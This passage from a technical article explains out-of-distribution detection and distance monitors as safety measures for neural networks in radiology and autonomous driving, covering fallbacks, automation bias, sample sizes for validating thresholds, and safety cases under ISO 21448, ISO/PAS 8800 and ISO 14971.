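A distance score can at best stand in for g, and it leaves out r and π. In a synthetic example from Franc and colleagues, a score based on g alone and a score combining r and g both had an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting outliers. Under the same limits on rejected familiar inputs and accepted outliers, the network misclassified 15.7% of the familiar inputs accepted using g alone and 13.3% of those accepted using the combined score. The formula also has a weakness, because it assigns the full cost c₂ to every answer to an outlier, even a correct one.

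*SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) proves that no method can reliably learn a near-optimal rule from familiar data alone without assumptions about the distributions. It proposes estimating g from a mixture of familiar inputs and outliers, which an engineer could collect by recording unlabelled inputs while the system is in use.

The consequences can also be hard to compare, as when one is a missed tumour and the other is ten minutes of a radiologist's time. In that case, an engineer can set a limit on errors and accept as many inputs as possible without exceeding it. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) plots the error among accepted inputs against the share accepted as the distance threshold varies. The curve shows whether any threshold meets the limit, but drawing it also requires labelled examples.

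### What happens after an alarm

A radiologist's review may not be a safe fallback. In the base-rate example, it would add 5,085 reviews. At three minutes each, they would take about 254 hours, or 2.8 hours for every abnormal scan among them. The radiologist would see more than 55 normal scans for each abnormal one and might begin to dismiss alarms without looking closely. If this happened with half of the true alarms, the monitor and the radiologist together would catch 45% of the abnormal scans instead of 90%.

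Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. A radiologist who sees "no emphysema" beside a flagged scan may agree too readily, so a clinic could hide the network's answer until the radiologist has recorded a diagnosis. Similarly, when a scan raises no alarm, staff may take that as confirmation that the network is right.

In a car, the fallback may have only seconds to work. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculate that a car travelling at 30 mph needs 25.84 metres to stop comfortably on dry asphalt and 50.72 metres on wet asphalt, assuming a reaction time of one second. Rain can trigger the monitor just when the car needs more distance to stop. If a false alarm makes the car brake suddenly, the driver behind may hit it.

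*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) argues that engineers should design the monitor and the fallback together. For example, a drone that can no longer rely on its camera should land, but not on a busy road. Sinha and colleagues solve this problem with a controller that restricts what the system does before an alarm. The controller continually plans two courses, one for normal operation and one that reaches a safe state without the camera-based network, and takes only actions that keep the second course available.

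Sinha and colleagues tested the approach in simulations of an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. The network had learned from images taken on clear mornings, and unfamiliar inputs were dangerous in this case. In all 20 runs without the safeguard, the network's estimates became much worse as soon as rain began, and the aircraft left the runway. They report safe operation and few false alarms with the safeguard. Their guarantee does not depend on the quality of the outlier score, though a poor score makes the system more cautious, but it requires examples of the unfamiliar conditions to calibrate the monitor.

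### What a safety argument has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when every component works as designed. Patel and Jung explain that the remaining risk must meet criteria set for the whole vehicle. The manufacturer must also evaluate how the system responds to triggering conditions, which start a reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. Rain might be one if it makes the car brake for an object that doesn't exist.

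ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. If an AI system meets its safety requirements for only some of the possible inputs, developers must identify this and report it to the builders of the larger system. Good average performance across all weather conditions is therefore not enough. Henriksson observed in 2023 that neither ISO 21448 nor the then forthcoming ISO/PAS 8800 explained how to evaluate safety measures for deep learning.

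A manufacturer that relies on a distance monitor would need to measure how many dangerous errors the monitor catches, and how many correct detections it rejects, in each relevant condition. It would also have to show that the fallback leaves people safer. A high AUROC for detecting outliers does not establish any of these things.

A manufacturer needs at least 299 independent, error-free recordings to choose a threshold that meets a 1% limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is just above 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent recordings is about 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. Patel and Jung's stricter test of the chosen threshold needs another 368 error-free recordings. These numbers apply separately to each condition, such as rain. The two public collections they used had only 150 and 45 independent recordings for validation, too few to show that any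 threshold met the limit.

When Patel and Jung treated individual frames as independent, some thresholds met the 1% limit after a change of conditions, but these accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. Every rejected detection is a car that the system ignores when it plans its path. They therefore also call for a limit on missed objects.

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to verify that each safety measure works and to check whether it creates new risks. For a distance monitor, the new risks include delayed diagnoses and tired reviewers. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's 2025 guiding principles on machine learning call for test data that represent the intended patients and for attention to how well people and the AI system perform together. A study to test this would have radiologists review flagged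 scans at a realistic base rate and would count the diagnoses that improve or get worse.

### Monitoring the operational design domain

A safety case applies only within the operational design domain, so the system also has to detect when it leaves that domain. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, assign this task to outlier detection, broadly defined. They distinguish inputs outside the domain, inputs inside it that the training data cover poorly, and inputs that the network learned badly despite adequate data. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside the domain but may appear in too few training images.

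A domain monitor can check the stated conditions directly, using a speedometer, a map, a clock or a rain sensor. A distance score measures how far an input's features are from the training data, so the two can give different results. The first three cases in the table use SMIRK, the simulated braking system limited to clear daylight and speeds up to 70 km/h.

| Case | Domain monitor | Distance score |
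|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road at 90 km/h | Alarm | Usually none, because a single image does not show the speed |
| Nightfall | Alarm | Alarm if the features record the darkness |
| Child beside the road in daylight | None | Possible alarm, because the training set contains no children |
| Rare European traffic sign | None | Possible alarm |
| Common sign that the network learned badly | None | Usually none |

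An alarm from the domain monitor means that the car has left the conditions for which the manufacturer argued that it was safe. But the monitor can check only conditions that someone specified in advance. A distance score can respond to a change that nobody listed, though it doesn't show whether that change matters.
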